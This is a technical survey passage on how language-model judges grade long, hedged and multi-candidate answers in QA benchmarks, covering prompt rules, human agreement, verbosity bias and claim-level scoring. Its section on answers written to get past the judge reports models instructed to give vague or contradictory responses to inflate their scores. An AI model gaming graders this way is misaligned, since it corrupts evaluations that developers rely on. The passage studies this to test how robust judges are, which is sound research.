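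The accepted range for the castle is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so the response that was 46 short now passes. The people who prepared the references set this range, so the judge no longer has to decide how close an answer must be.

A range can also be stricter than the old rule. One question asks how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The reference is 200, and a response gives 180. If the judge treats 200 as having one significant figure, 180 rounds to 200 and passes. A margin of 1% would accept only 198 to 202, so 180 would fail. Similarly, the new prompt's range for "120k" is 118k to 122k, which excludes 115k and 124k.

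### Stricter and looser prompts

Other researchers have adapted the SimpleQA prompt or written their own, and they treat extra content differently.

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Its grading prompt keeps most of the original SimpleQA prompt, including the ban on incorrect information in hedged responses, but removes the rule about significant figures and adds one that denies credit to a response with "any internal inconsistency". In the example given, the question is how many basketball players have scored at least 60 points in a regular-season NBA game since 2024, and the reference is 8. A response fails if it gives the number as 8 but lists seven or nine players.

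A judge can find such an error by comparing two parts of the response, so it needs no outside knowledge. The rule doesn't catch C, which is false but consistent.

*SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about pages from scientific papers. Five judge models vote on each response, with instructions to reject any that contradicts the reference, omits required information or introduces "a substantive error". The prompt doesn't define "substantive". Suppose a question asks who scored in a World Cup quarter-final, and a response names the right scorer but the wrong winner. That would be a serious mistake in a match report, but a judge could decide that it isn't substantive here because it has no bearing on who scored.

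The five judges also see only the question, the reference and the response, so they can't check extra claims against the scientific paper. This may matter little, because Yu and colleagues tell the tested models to return only the final answer.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest of these prompts. Its judge accepts any response that "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer, and it ignores explanations and hedges. D covers the correct answer, and so would a list of twenty footballers that included Weghorst. The judge therefore has the same main weakness as containment, although it recognises paraphrases.

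Yeh and colleagues had a reason to ignore hedges. They study whether the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right, and a judge that marked down tentative answers would mix up confidence with correctness. But ignoring hedges doesn't require giving credit for lists, so they could have combined their rule on hedges with the commitment rule from SimpleQA Verified.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* is at the other extreme, with judges that accept only the listed answers, allowing for differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing. They must reject synonyms and paraphrases. The tested models must answer in one to three words, without explanation. This is close to exact match, and the setup doesn't obviously allow for a sentence like B.

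### The four responses under each prompt

The table shows the grade each response about Weghorst would receive under each prompt, based on a reading of the prompt's wording. No judge produced these grades, and a real one might misapply a rule or lack information about who won the match.

| Rule in the prompt | A: the name alone | B: true additions | C: one false addition | D: two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
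| SimpleQA | Correct | Correct | Correct, unless the ban on incorrect information applies to every response | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct | Correct | Correct | Not attempted if the names are rival candidates, otherwise incorrect |
| SimpleQA plus a ban on inconsistency | Correct | Correct | Same as SimpleQA | Incorrect |
| Reject a "substantive error" | Correct | Correct | Incorrect if the wrong winner counts as substantive | Incorrect |
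| "Matches, implies or covers" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Listed answers only | Correct | Probably incorrect | Probably incorrect | Incorrect |

B passes under every rule except the last, so most of these prompts don't penalise over-explanation. The grades for C and D vary by prompt. D can receive any of the three grades, even though OpenAI's paper presents it as a typical incorrect response.

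A judge can grade C under SimpleQA Verified without information about who won, but the ban on substantive errors requires the result of the match, which a model may not have learned if the question is obscure. Two judges could then apply that ban as written and disagree because only one has learned the result.

### Extracting the answer first

Another way to deal with a long response is to extract its final answer and compare that with the reference. The judge prompts for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of difficult web searches, instruct the judge to do this.

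Researchers can also have the tested model label which part of its output is the answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) use exact match and token F1 to score only the text after the label "Answer:", which they tell models to write before each answer.

Extraction makes even word matching usable on long responses. Reducing B to "Wout Weghorst" raises its token F1 from 0.33 to 1. But extraction reduces C to the same two words, which removes its false claim before the comparison. A grader that is given only the extract can't enforce a ban on false additions, however strict the wording.

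D gives two names, so its grade depends on which the extractor keeps. If it keeps both, D is marked wrong. An extractor that can see the reference may favour the name that matches, and D would then be marked correct even though it did not commit to either name.

#### When extraction fails

Sometimes a program can't find the answer at all. For multiple-choice questions, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses text patterns to find the chosen letter. If none of them fits, an LLM judge reads the response and looks for the letter among any extra explanation. The published totals for the English test show how much this second step can matter:

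| Model | Unreadable responses excluded | Unreadable responses graded by the judge | Unreadable responses counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95/103 = 92.2% | 129/137 = 94.2% | 95/137 = 69.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52/97 = 53.6% | 67/137 = 48.9% | 52/137 = 38.0% |

The benchmark reports the middle column, and the last column is calculated from the same totals. All 34 of Claude's unreadable responses were correct, compared with 15 of Qwen's 40. Counting unreadable responses as wrong would have lowered Claude's score by 25 points because of formatting. Excluding them would have inflated Qwen's score, because its unreadable responses were less often correct than its readable ones.

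#### Earlier attempts

In the experiments by Handa and Azad, a simulated user reveals a question in pieces over several turns, and the model may try to answer after each piece. The conversation's score is the highest F1 of any attempt. If a model answers "Virgil van Dijk" and then, after another clue, "Wout Weghorst", the conversation scores 1.

The rule makes some sense, because the model had less information when it made the first attempt. But anyone who looks only at the score won't see the wrong answer, and a real user might have stopped reading at that answer. The commitment rule in SimpleQA Verified instead grades the candidate that the response settles on, even if an earlier candidate was better.

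#### Reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* keeps this reasoning from its judges. Two reasons to do so are that the reasoning is long and that it often mentions candidates the model later rejects. Suppose the reference is "Weghorst", and a model considers him but rejects him and answers "Virgil van Dijk". A judge that sees the reasoning and accepts any response that "covers" the reference may give credit for the rejected answer. If the model instead considers van Dijk but answers "Weghorst", a strict judge may treat the mention of van Dijk as a contradiction.

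Removing the reasoning also removes evidence of how the model reached its answer, which may have been a guess or based on a false belief about the match. If the model wrongly states in its reasoning that the Netherlands won on penalties, then gives "Wout Weghorst" as its final answer, the judge sees only that name.

False claims in a response's reasoning can mislead users only if the app displays that reasoning. When it does, the judge's grade doesn't cover some of the errors users may read.

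Comparing models raises a further difficulty because some put their reasoning in a separate block that a program can delete, while others reason in the body of the response. The same false statement would be deleted with the reasoning block in one model's response but remain in another's.

### Comparing scores from different prompts

Two published scores for the same questions may not be comparable if the researchers used different grading rules. In a rare measurement of this effect, Haas and colleagues found that adding ranges to the numeric reference answers raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 are only 0.4 points apart on the finished benchmark. If researchers graded only one of them with ranges, the effect of the different rules could easily be larger than that gap.

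A new prompt doesn't always change the total much. Wei and colleagues report an F-score of 38.4% for GPT-4o on the original SimpleQA. The figures from Haas and colleagues imply the same score, although they used a newer judge, GPT-4.1. One matching total is weak evidence, because changes in individual grades may have cancelled out.

A new rule for the judge could change how models rank, because it is unlikely to move every model's score by the same amount. Models differ in how they write and how often they commit to an answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the judge counted 99.3% of GPT-4.1's responses as attempts, but 35.5% of Claude Opus 4's. A change in how the judge treats refusals and uncommitted answers could therefore affect Claude Opus 4's score far more than GPT-4.1's.

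The rule on C may matter less, at least on easy questions. It would affect only 0.6% of GPT-4o's responses to the school questions used by Yotkova and colleagues. It would probably affect more on SimpleQA, where the questions are more obscure.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a simpler score, the share of all questions answered correctly, which doesn't change when a response moves between incorrect and not attempted. In the example with 100 questions, this share is 50% under both rules, while the F-score differs by three points. It also allows a rough comparison with results from prompts such as that of Yu and colleagues, which have only two grades and treat a refusal as incorrect.

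This doesn't work for C, because a stored grade of "correct" doesn't show whether the response also contained a false claim. To compare two models under a stricter or looser rule, someone has to keep the full responses and grade them all again with the same prompt and judge.

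## How language-model judges treat long, hedged and multiple answers

A judge may not apply its prompt as written. Researchers check this by having people grade the same responses and comparing the verdicts. On plain answers with a clear reference, recent judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They do less well on answers that hedge, add detail or leave detail out, though few experiments vary just one of these at a time.

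### Agreement with people

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare several ways of testing what a model can answer. They favour answer matching, in which the tested model answers freely and an LLM judge, called a matcher, sees the reference and decides whether the response means the same. The alternatives include multiple choice and an LLM judge that must decide whether the response is right without seeing a reference.

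They measure agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of responses on which the graders agree. Pₑ comes from averaging the two graders' rates for each verdict, squaring the averages and adding them up. In the earlier example, the grader accepts all 100 responses and people accept only 90, so Pₒ is 0.90. The average rates are 95% for "correct" and 5% for "incorrect", so Pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and π is −0.05, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

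The first comparison uses difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A program can check these answers reliably, so it replaces human graders.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as a matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
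| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

DeepSeek v3 graded answers far better with the reference than without it, and a tiny matcher with the reference beat a huge judge without one. Comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than solving the problem. Multiple choice did badly mostly because the tested model often picked the right option on problems it got wrong when it had to write its own answer.

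For the second comparison, Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects). People graded responses from four models, spending more than a minute on each, and often searched the web. The best matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as two people agreed with each other. Leading judges without a reference did worse, and in more than 80% of their errors they marked a wrong answer as correct.

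These results are good evidence that judges can recognise a correct direct answer in different words. They are weaker evidence about how judges handle side claims, because the human graders also decided by comparing each response with the reference. Both the person and the matcher could accept a response like C without checking who won the match. The comparison also covers only questions that both annotators thought had a single, specific answer, which excluded more than half of the original questions. Chandak and colleagues note that they did not test whether vague or multiple answers could fool a matcher.

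### Missing detail and added detail

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used eleven LLM judges to grade nine models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. Human graders agreed almost perfectly with the human majority verdict, with a Scott's pi of 0.96, while the best LLM judge reached 0.88. Even the best judges gave some models scores up to five points away from the human scores.

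The researchers then labelled the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model and measured how often two of the best judges rejected answers with each kind of error. Their example question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the reference answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I".

| Error | Example | Rejected by GPT-4 Turbo | Rejected by Llama-3 70B |
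|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many names | All five, plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few names | Only four names | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Under-specified | "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers | 33.9% | 23.3% |

Answers with too many names resemble D, and both judges rejected about nine in ten of them. However, this error made up only 2.7% of the total, or about eleven answers, judging by the published percentages. Under-specified answers were much more common, and the judges accepted most of them. Some readers would too, since "Elizabeth" is probably enough to identify the Tudor queen.

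Thakur and colleagues summarise each judge's errors with two numbers. They assume that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P꜀ and otherwise returns "correct" with probability P₊. It follows that

- strict error = (1 − P꜀)(1 − P₊)
- lenient error = (1 − P꜀)P₊

GPT-4 Turbo has a P꜀ of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, which gives a strict error of 0.04 and a lenient error of 0.09. Llama-3 70B has the same P꜀ but a P₊ of 0.90, which gives a strict error of 0.01 and a lenient error of 0.12. By this estimate, both judges were more likely to accept a given wrong answer than to reject a given correct one.

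The tested models were told to answer briefly and shown five examples of short answers, so the study contains few responses like B or C. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* included longer responses, and its GPT-4 judge accepted 9 of 47 answers with unsupported content.

A judge can also be too strict with longer answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) covers questions about fire-safety rules that people sent to the South Korean authorities. GPT-4o answered the questions and then graded its own answers against the official replies, while two of the paper's authors graded them independently. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People judged 72% of the answers correct, so the strict error (the share of correct answers rejected) is 10.8 / 72 = 0.15, and the lenient error (the share of incorrect answers accepted) is 0.9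 / 28 = 0.03.

*Beyond Case Law* reports that most of the wrong rejections occurred when the official reply was concise, and that the judge tended to penalise answers that gave more specific detail. The prompt's only criteria are that the answer be factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the reference, neither of which rules out added detail. But elsewhere the paper illustrates the same errors with answers that are accurate but not specific enough. It doesn't count the two kinds separately, so the 10.8% is an upper limit on how often the judge wrongly penalised over-explanation.

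### Hedged answers

A hedge adds words without changing the direct answer, so its effect is easier to isolate than that of a side claim. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) starts with 2,000 human-graded answers, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's New Bing. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a phrase of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and once with a phrase of confidence. Human annotators checked the new versions and made them sound natural. Five language-model judges then graded every version against the reference.

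The table shows the errors on GPT-4's answers, in per cent.

| Judge | Strict error, plain | Strict error, hedged | Lenient error, plain | Lenient error, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5.0 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 5.2 | 8.2 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4 | 22.6 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.5 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.3 | 26.3 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Hedging made four of the five judges less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo became slightly more likely to accept one. Llama-3 8B rejected over half of the correct answers once they included a hedge. GPT-4o's strict error more than tripled with hedging, but rose only from 7.3% to 8.8% with phrases of confidence.

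People hardly reacted to the hedges. In a sample of 100 questions, human graders matched the original labels 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. A model that hedges could therefore score lower with some of these judges than with people, even if it gives the same answers.

Part of the effect may come from hedges that sound like refusals. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer, so a judge could take the opening to mean that the model hasn't answered. The hedging rules in the SimpleQA prompt and in the revision by Haas and colleagues might reduce the problem, but this experiment didn't test them. The other prompting methods that the researchers tried reduced the effect somewhat but didn't remove it.

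The five judges are all old, and their results differ too much to predict how a current judge will treat hedges. Because of this variation, anyone using a new judge should first test it on hedged answers.

### Answers written to get past the judge

A developer could also train or instruct a model to write whatever a judge is likely to accept. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested some simple ways of doing this. They gave GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro without the options, and asked for four kinds of response:

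- Baseline: a concise answer of three or four sentences.
- Verbose: an answer of 10 to 15 sentences.
- Strategic: a vague answer that may include several candidates if the model is unsure.
- Forward: a contradictory answer, with the best option near the start and the worst one near the end, and both presented as equally valid. For this version, the model did see the options.

Four matchers graded the responses: GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. Each matcher graded every response twice, once as either 0 or 1 and once on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

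The manipulated responses mostly scored lower than the baseline ones, and Khatore and colleagues conclude that answer matching is generally robust to simple tricks. They name Gemma on GPQA-Diamond as the only exception, but in their detailed figures for that test, strategic responses sometimes gained with other matchers too. Across 32 combinations of matcher, tested model, subject area and scoring method, strategic responses scored lower on average than baseline ones in 20 and higher in 12, and 8 of those 12 involve a matcher other than Gemma. The gains are small, at most 0.30 standard deviations of the scores, while the largest loss is 0.79.

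#### What the lower scores mean

A lower score is evidence that the judge is robust only if the response deserved the same grade as before, or deserved to fail and the judge detected this. The study has no human grades for the manipulated responses, so it can't show which lower scores were correct.

Its printed example of a strategic response omits the correct answer and lists no rival ones. The question is how the wavelengths emitted by a lithium ion with one electron compare with those of hydrogen. The baseline response states that they are one ninth as long. The strategic response says that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", but doesn't give the figure. A careful human grader could reject it as incomplete, so a rejection by the matcher would show only that it detected the missing answer, not how it treats a response like D, which contains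 the right name and a wrong one.

Such responses are likely because the model is instructed to be vague and told that it doesn't need to be accurate. Some of the drop in score is therefore probably a real drop in quality.

The verbose responses have a similar weakness. Khatore and colleagues describe this condition as adding length without changing the content, but the model wrote a new response of 10 to 15 sentences from scratch. In doing so, it could reach a different answer, make a mistake in the extra sentences that contradicted its own conclusion, or reason more carefully and get a hard question right. Any of these could change the score, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length.

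Forward responses come closest to D, because they are supposed to contain both the correct answer and a wrong one. But the prompt, as printed, leaves the model to identify the best option, and it may choose wrongly on difficult questions. If the response doesn't include the correct answer, there is no contradiction for the matcher to miss.

#### A matcher that accepted too much

Gemma-2-2B gave much higher scores on GPQA-Diamond than the other matchers, and on some parts of the data it accepted every response. This distorts the study's attack success rate because, with 0-or-1 verdicts, an attack succeeds if the matcher rejects the baseline response and accepts the manipulated one. A matcher that accepts nearly all baseline responses leaves few questions on which an attack could succeed. In one combination, the success rate against Gemma was exactly 0, which could mean either that it resisted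 every attack or that it accepted almost every response.

Gemma's small size, about two billion parameters, isn't a full explanation. In tests by Chandak and colleagues, an even smaller Qwen3 model was an almost perfect matcher, though on mathematics answers, which are easier to compare. Anyone who wants to use a small matcher has to check that model on the kind of answers it will grade.

### Verdicts or scores

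Khatore and colleagues also recommend 0-or-1 verdicts over scores from 0 to 1, because attacks succeeded more often with scores. For strategic responses on GPQA-Diamond, attacks succeeded 4% of the time with verdicts and 29% with scores, averaged over the 16 combinations.

The success rates for verdicts and scores measure different things. With verdicts, a response has to go from rejected to accepted, but with scores any increase counts, even from 0.3 to 0.4. A scale with eleven possible values also leaves more room for small, meaningless changes. In one combination, 48.9% of the strategic responses scored higher than the baseline, but the average score rose by only 0.06 standard deviations, so lower scores on other questions must have cancelled out most of the gains.

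The better reason to prefer verdicts to scores is that they can be stricter. Feng and colleagues compared three judges that saw the same references. The judge with two possible verdicts had a lenient error of 0.027, compared with 0.062 for one that gave a score from 0 to 1. The verdict judge's strict error was higher, though, at 0.198 compared with 0.169, so the choice depends on which error does more harm.

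Other studies suggest that judges agree more with people when the scale is coarse. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades long research reports against lists of criteria, found agreement of 0.72 to 0.76 (macro F1, which weights each grade equally) when each criterion was either met or not. Agreement was about 20 points lower when the judge could also give partial credit, though some of that gap is unavoidable because it's harder to agree on three grades than on two. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the strongest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither study used short reference answers, so they only indirectly support using two verdicts here.

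### Does a longer answer get a better grade?

Verbosity bias is the tendency of judges to favour longer responses, even those that are less clear or less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from paired comparison, where a judge picks the better of two responses, usually without a reference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for this bias by using repetition to lengthen 23 answers that contained numbered lists. All the judges sometimes preferred the longer version, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists verbosity among a dozen or so biases of LLM judges.

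Longer responses often contain more information, so a judge may reasonably prefer them. Borisov and colleagues cite research that found this to be the main reason longer responses win. *Judging the Judges* (2026; not the paper of the same title by Thakur and colleagues) tested for a preference for length itself, using 50 pairs in which the longer response elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. Three judge models still favoured the longer version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where 0 means no preference. In 25 other pairs, a program had cut off more than half of a complete answer, and the same judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time.

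*BabelJudge* (2026) uses a simpler test of length that works in any language. A program repeats some of a response's sentences at the end, which makes it longer and slightly worse. A judge that prefers the padded version must be reacting to length.

Some newer reward models instead prefer concise answers. Fein and colleagues measured this on school mathematics problems, without a reference, by rewriting correct solutions to be at least two or three times as long with the same final answer. One recent reward model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. An older model preferred the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose.

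#### Paired comparison and grading are different tasks

A preference that decides many paired comparisons may have little effect on grades. For example, a judge might estimate how well each response answers the question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add a bonus of 0.02 if the response is long. In a paired comparison, a long response will then always beat an equally good short one, however small the bonus.

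Now suppose the judge grades one response at a time and accepts anything above 0.5. The bonus changes the verdict only for responses with an estimate between 0.48 and 0.50, which is 2% of them if the estimates are spread evenly. With a clear reference such as "Wout Weghorst", most estimates should be close to 0 or 1, so the share is probably smaller.

Length could also have the opposite effect when there is a reference. A long response looks less like a two-word reference than a short one does, so a judge that relies too much on resemblance will reject some correct elaborations. The fire-safety results may be an example. Experiments on reference-based grading are therefore needed to establish the size and even the direction of the effect.

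No 2026 study discussed here gives a judge the reference, keeps the direct answer fixed and changes only the length of the rest. None changes only the truth of a side claim either. Testing the effect of a false side claim would need many pairs like B and C, which differ only in whether they say Argentina or the Netherlands won on penalties. If a judge accepted both at the same rate, the truth of the side claim would not be affecting its grades. If it accepted B more often, the difference would show how much the false claim lowered acceptance. Human readers could grade the same pairs to show how many of them reject C.

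### When the judge disagrees with the reference

The knowledge from training that lets a judge reject C can also lead it to ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones.

Each question had two references, the original and a replacement, and two one-sentence responses, one matching each reference. A judge that follows its instructions should accept a response that matches the reference in the prompt, even if both are false. In the harshest version, the replacement was an answer to another question in the same dataset. The table shows the accuracy of five judges on science questions from the SciQ dataset.

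| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the responses matched the reference in the prompt, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored no higher than that with replaced references. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted responses that contradicted the reference, presumably because they were true.

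The failures seem to come from a conflict with what the judge learned in training. When the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell more for stable facts than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

On SciQ, stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. When the replacement was a plausible wrong answer instead of an unrelated one, the loss was 22.0 points with the standard prompt and 17.8 with step-by-step reasoning.

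Lee and colleagues found that larger models weren't consistently more reliable. But the problem is much smaller in some newer judges. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and turning on Qwen3-30B's built-in reasoning removed most of its loss on SciQ. The experiment doesn't show whether those judges would still notice a false side claim, since a judge can follow the reference on the direct answer and also check the rest.

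The test also counts a verdict as an error whenever it departs from the reference, even if the reference is false. In a real benchmark, a judge that overrides a wrong reference may give the correct grade. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, reviewed 40 references that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

### What an expert reference adds

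Krumdick and colleagues measured how much judges depend on a good reference. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions. Six models answered these questions and the 40 from the older benchmark, and three annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses. Each judge then graded the same responses with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, or with one written by a human.

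When GPT-4o judged answers to questions that it had itself answered wrongly, its agreement with the experts was close to chance unless it had a human-written reference. Cohen's kappa was 0.16 with no reference, 0.13 with GPT-4o's own answer as the reference, and 0.81 with a human-written one. On questions that it had answered correctly, kappa was 0.46, 0.52 and 0.59 in the same order.

The judges did worse with a slightly wrong reference than with no reference. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across five judges was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a human reference that the researchers had edited to be wrong. The judges mostly followed the wrong references and rejected correct responses, but in some cases a judge identified the error and graded the response correctly.

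This study is relevant to side claims because its annotators were told to fail a response if any part of it was wrong, a rule that would reject C. It is also relevant because its references were full solutions, so a judge had more to compare with than a single number.

One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. In the reference solution, nine months of the lease cost $7,875, of which the company has paid $3,000, so it has to record the remaining $4,875 as owed. Suppose a response gets the $7,875 right but states that the company owes $5,875. A judge with the full solution can find the mistake by comparing the two amounts owed. If the reference were only "$7,875", the judge would have to redo the calculation.

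## Checking the added claims against facts

A short reference can't help a grader choose between responses B and C. If the Netherlands had won the shoot-out in 2022, Weghorst's goals would still count, so the question and the reference would stay the same, but C would be true and B false. A grader that uses only the question, the reference and the response would have the same input in both cases, so if it prefers B to C now, it would still prefer B when B was false.

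The exceptions are false claims that conflict with one of those texts or with something the grader learned in training. Such conflicts probably help CAP, the entailment score from Yotkova and colleagues, to mark down some false additions. But what a grader learned in training is also outside knowledge, and it is hard to inspect or update.

Researchers have used outside facts more explicitly in two ways. Some split a response into claims and check each one. Others look up facts relevant to the question and give them to the grader.

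### Required facts and a length allowance

Grading a long answer piece by piece goes back to TREC. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes a pilot with 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", where a good answer has several parts. Grading took three steps:

1. An assessor read all the systems' responses and listed "nuggets", which are facts that a response either clearly contains or doesn't.
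2. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good response must include them. The others were welcome but not required.
3. The assessor went through each response and marked the nuggets it contained, whatever the wording.

This gives recall, the share of vital nuggets that the response contains. Precision would be the share of the response's facts that are on the list, but assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in a response. Voorhees illustrates the problem by asking how many facts there are in a fragment about someone who "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of *Rear Window*. Recall alone isn't enough, because a system could score perfectly by returning the whole document collection. TREC therefore used response length as a rough substitute for precision.

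Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, gives the formulas:

- Recall R = vital nuggets matched / vital nuggets on the list.
- Allowance = 100 characters for each nugget matched, vital or not. Spaces don't count.
- Precision P = 1 if the response is no longer than the allowance. Otherwise P = 1 − (length − allowance) / length, which simplifies to allowance / length.
- F = 10PR / (9P + R), which treats recall as three times as important as precision (β = 3 in the general formula).

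Suppose a list has four vital nuggets, and a response of 900 characters contains three of them and two others. Recall is 3/4 = 0.75. The five matched nuggets earn an allowance of 500 characters, so precision is 500/900 = 0.56. The score is

F = 10 × 0.556 × 0.75 / (9 × 0.556 + 0.75) = 0.72

Cutting the response to 500 characters without losing a nugget would raise the score only to 0.77. Fitting the fourth vital nugget into the original 900 characters would raise it to 0.95.

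The method handles over-explanation well because it usually doesn't penalise welcome but optional facts. Such a fact adds nothing to recall, but it raises the length allowance by 100 characters. The method penalises all other extra text equally per character, whether it is false, true but irrelevant, or padding.

If Weghorst's goal were the only nugget for the football question, the formula would give all four responses a score of 1, because even C is shorter than 100 characters. TREC didn't use the formula for such questions and continued to require exact answers to them.

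### Splitting a response into claims

Language models can make the list of claims that TREC's assessors couldn't. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which scores a response by the share of its claims that a trusted source supports. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the general procedure, which many later methods share:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the response into short claims.
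2. A search component retrieves evidence for each claim, for example from Wikipedia or the web.
3. A verifier labels each claim as supported or not supported.
4. A program combines the labels into one score.

A nugget list is specific to the question and covers what a good answer needs. This procedure takes its claims from the response, so it needs no reference answer and covers whatever the model added. The table applies it to the four responses, assuming perfect evidence. The last row is a new response, which names van Dijk as the scorer and adds that the match ended 2–2, that Argentina won on penalties and that their goalkeeper saved van Dijk's kick.

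| Response | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the name alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: true additions | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| C: one false addition | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| D: two names | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Wrong name, three true additions | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

B now scores above C, and A and B both get full marks, so a true addition is not penalised. But the response that names the wrong scorer also scores above C, because the direct answer counts as only one claim among several. For the same reason, padding C with seven more true facts about the match would raise its score from 0.67 to 0.90.

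#### A wrong answer hidden among true claims

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a wrong direct answer lowers the score. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in answer to each of 6,733 queries, then made two altered versions of each paragraph. One omitted the most important piece of information, and the other falsified it. For example, when the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the false version changed "Apache" to "Sioux" and little else.

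For the 3,000 queries with a single answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the original paragraphs and 76.6% for the falsified ones. This small drop is roughly what one would expect from the formula, since each paragraph had about 22 claims and one false claim therefore lowers the score by 1/22, or about 4.5 percentage points. The average hardly changed when the key information was missing.

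Wanner and colleagues then had a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the query. When they counted only vital claims, the score fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. They also flagged any response with at least one unsupported vital claim, which caught 89.5% of the falsified responses but also flagged 45.0% of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

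A less drastic option is to give every claim a weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025) takes the weights from a ranking of facts by importance. It then divides the total weight of the true claims by the total weight of all claims. If the direct answer has a weight of 3 and every other claim has a weight of 1, C scores (3 + 1) / 5 = 0.80. The response with the wrong scorer and three true additions scores 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.50, so it now correctly ranks below C.

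However, the more weight the direct answer has, the less a false addition lowers the score. With a weight of 10, C scores 11/12 = 0.92, and if only vital claims count, it probably gets full marks. Whoever chooses the weights has to decide first how serious C's mistake is, and Wanner and colleagues do not specify where the values should come from. Some fields have a natural basis for them. *VetScore* (2026), for example, weights claims in veterinary answers by risk.

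#### Rewarding short or long responses

A score based only on precision favours responses that make few claims. In an extreme case reported in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), one model replied to requests for biographies with a sentence or less, averaging 0.4 supported claims per response. It still had the highest precision of six models, 37.4%. The ordinary version of the same model averaged 12 supported claims per response and had a precision of 35.1%.

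Precision can also depend mostly on how responses without claims are scored. On a set of general factual requests, the same terse model had a precision of 10.1% when these responses scored 0 and 78.1% when they were left out.

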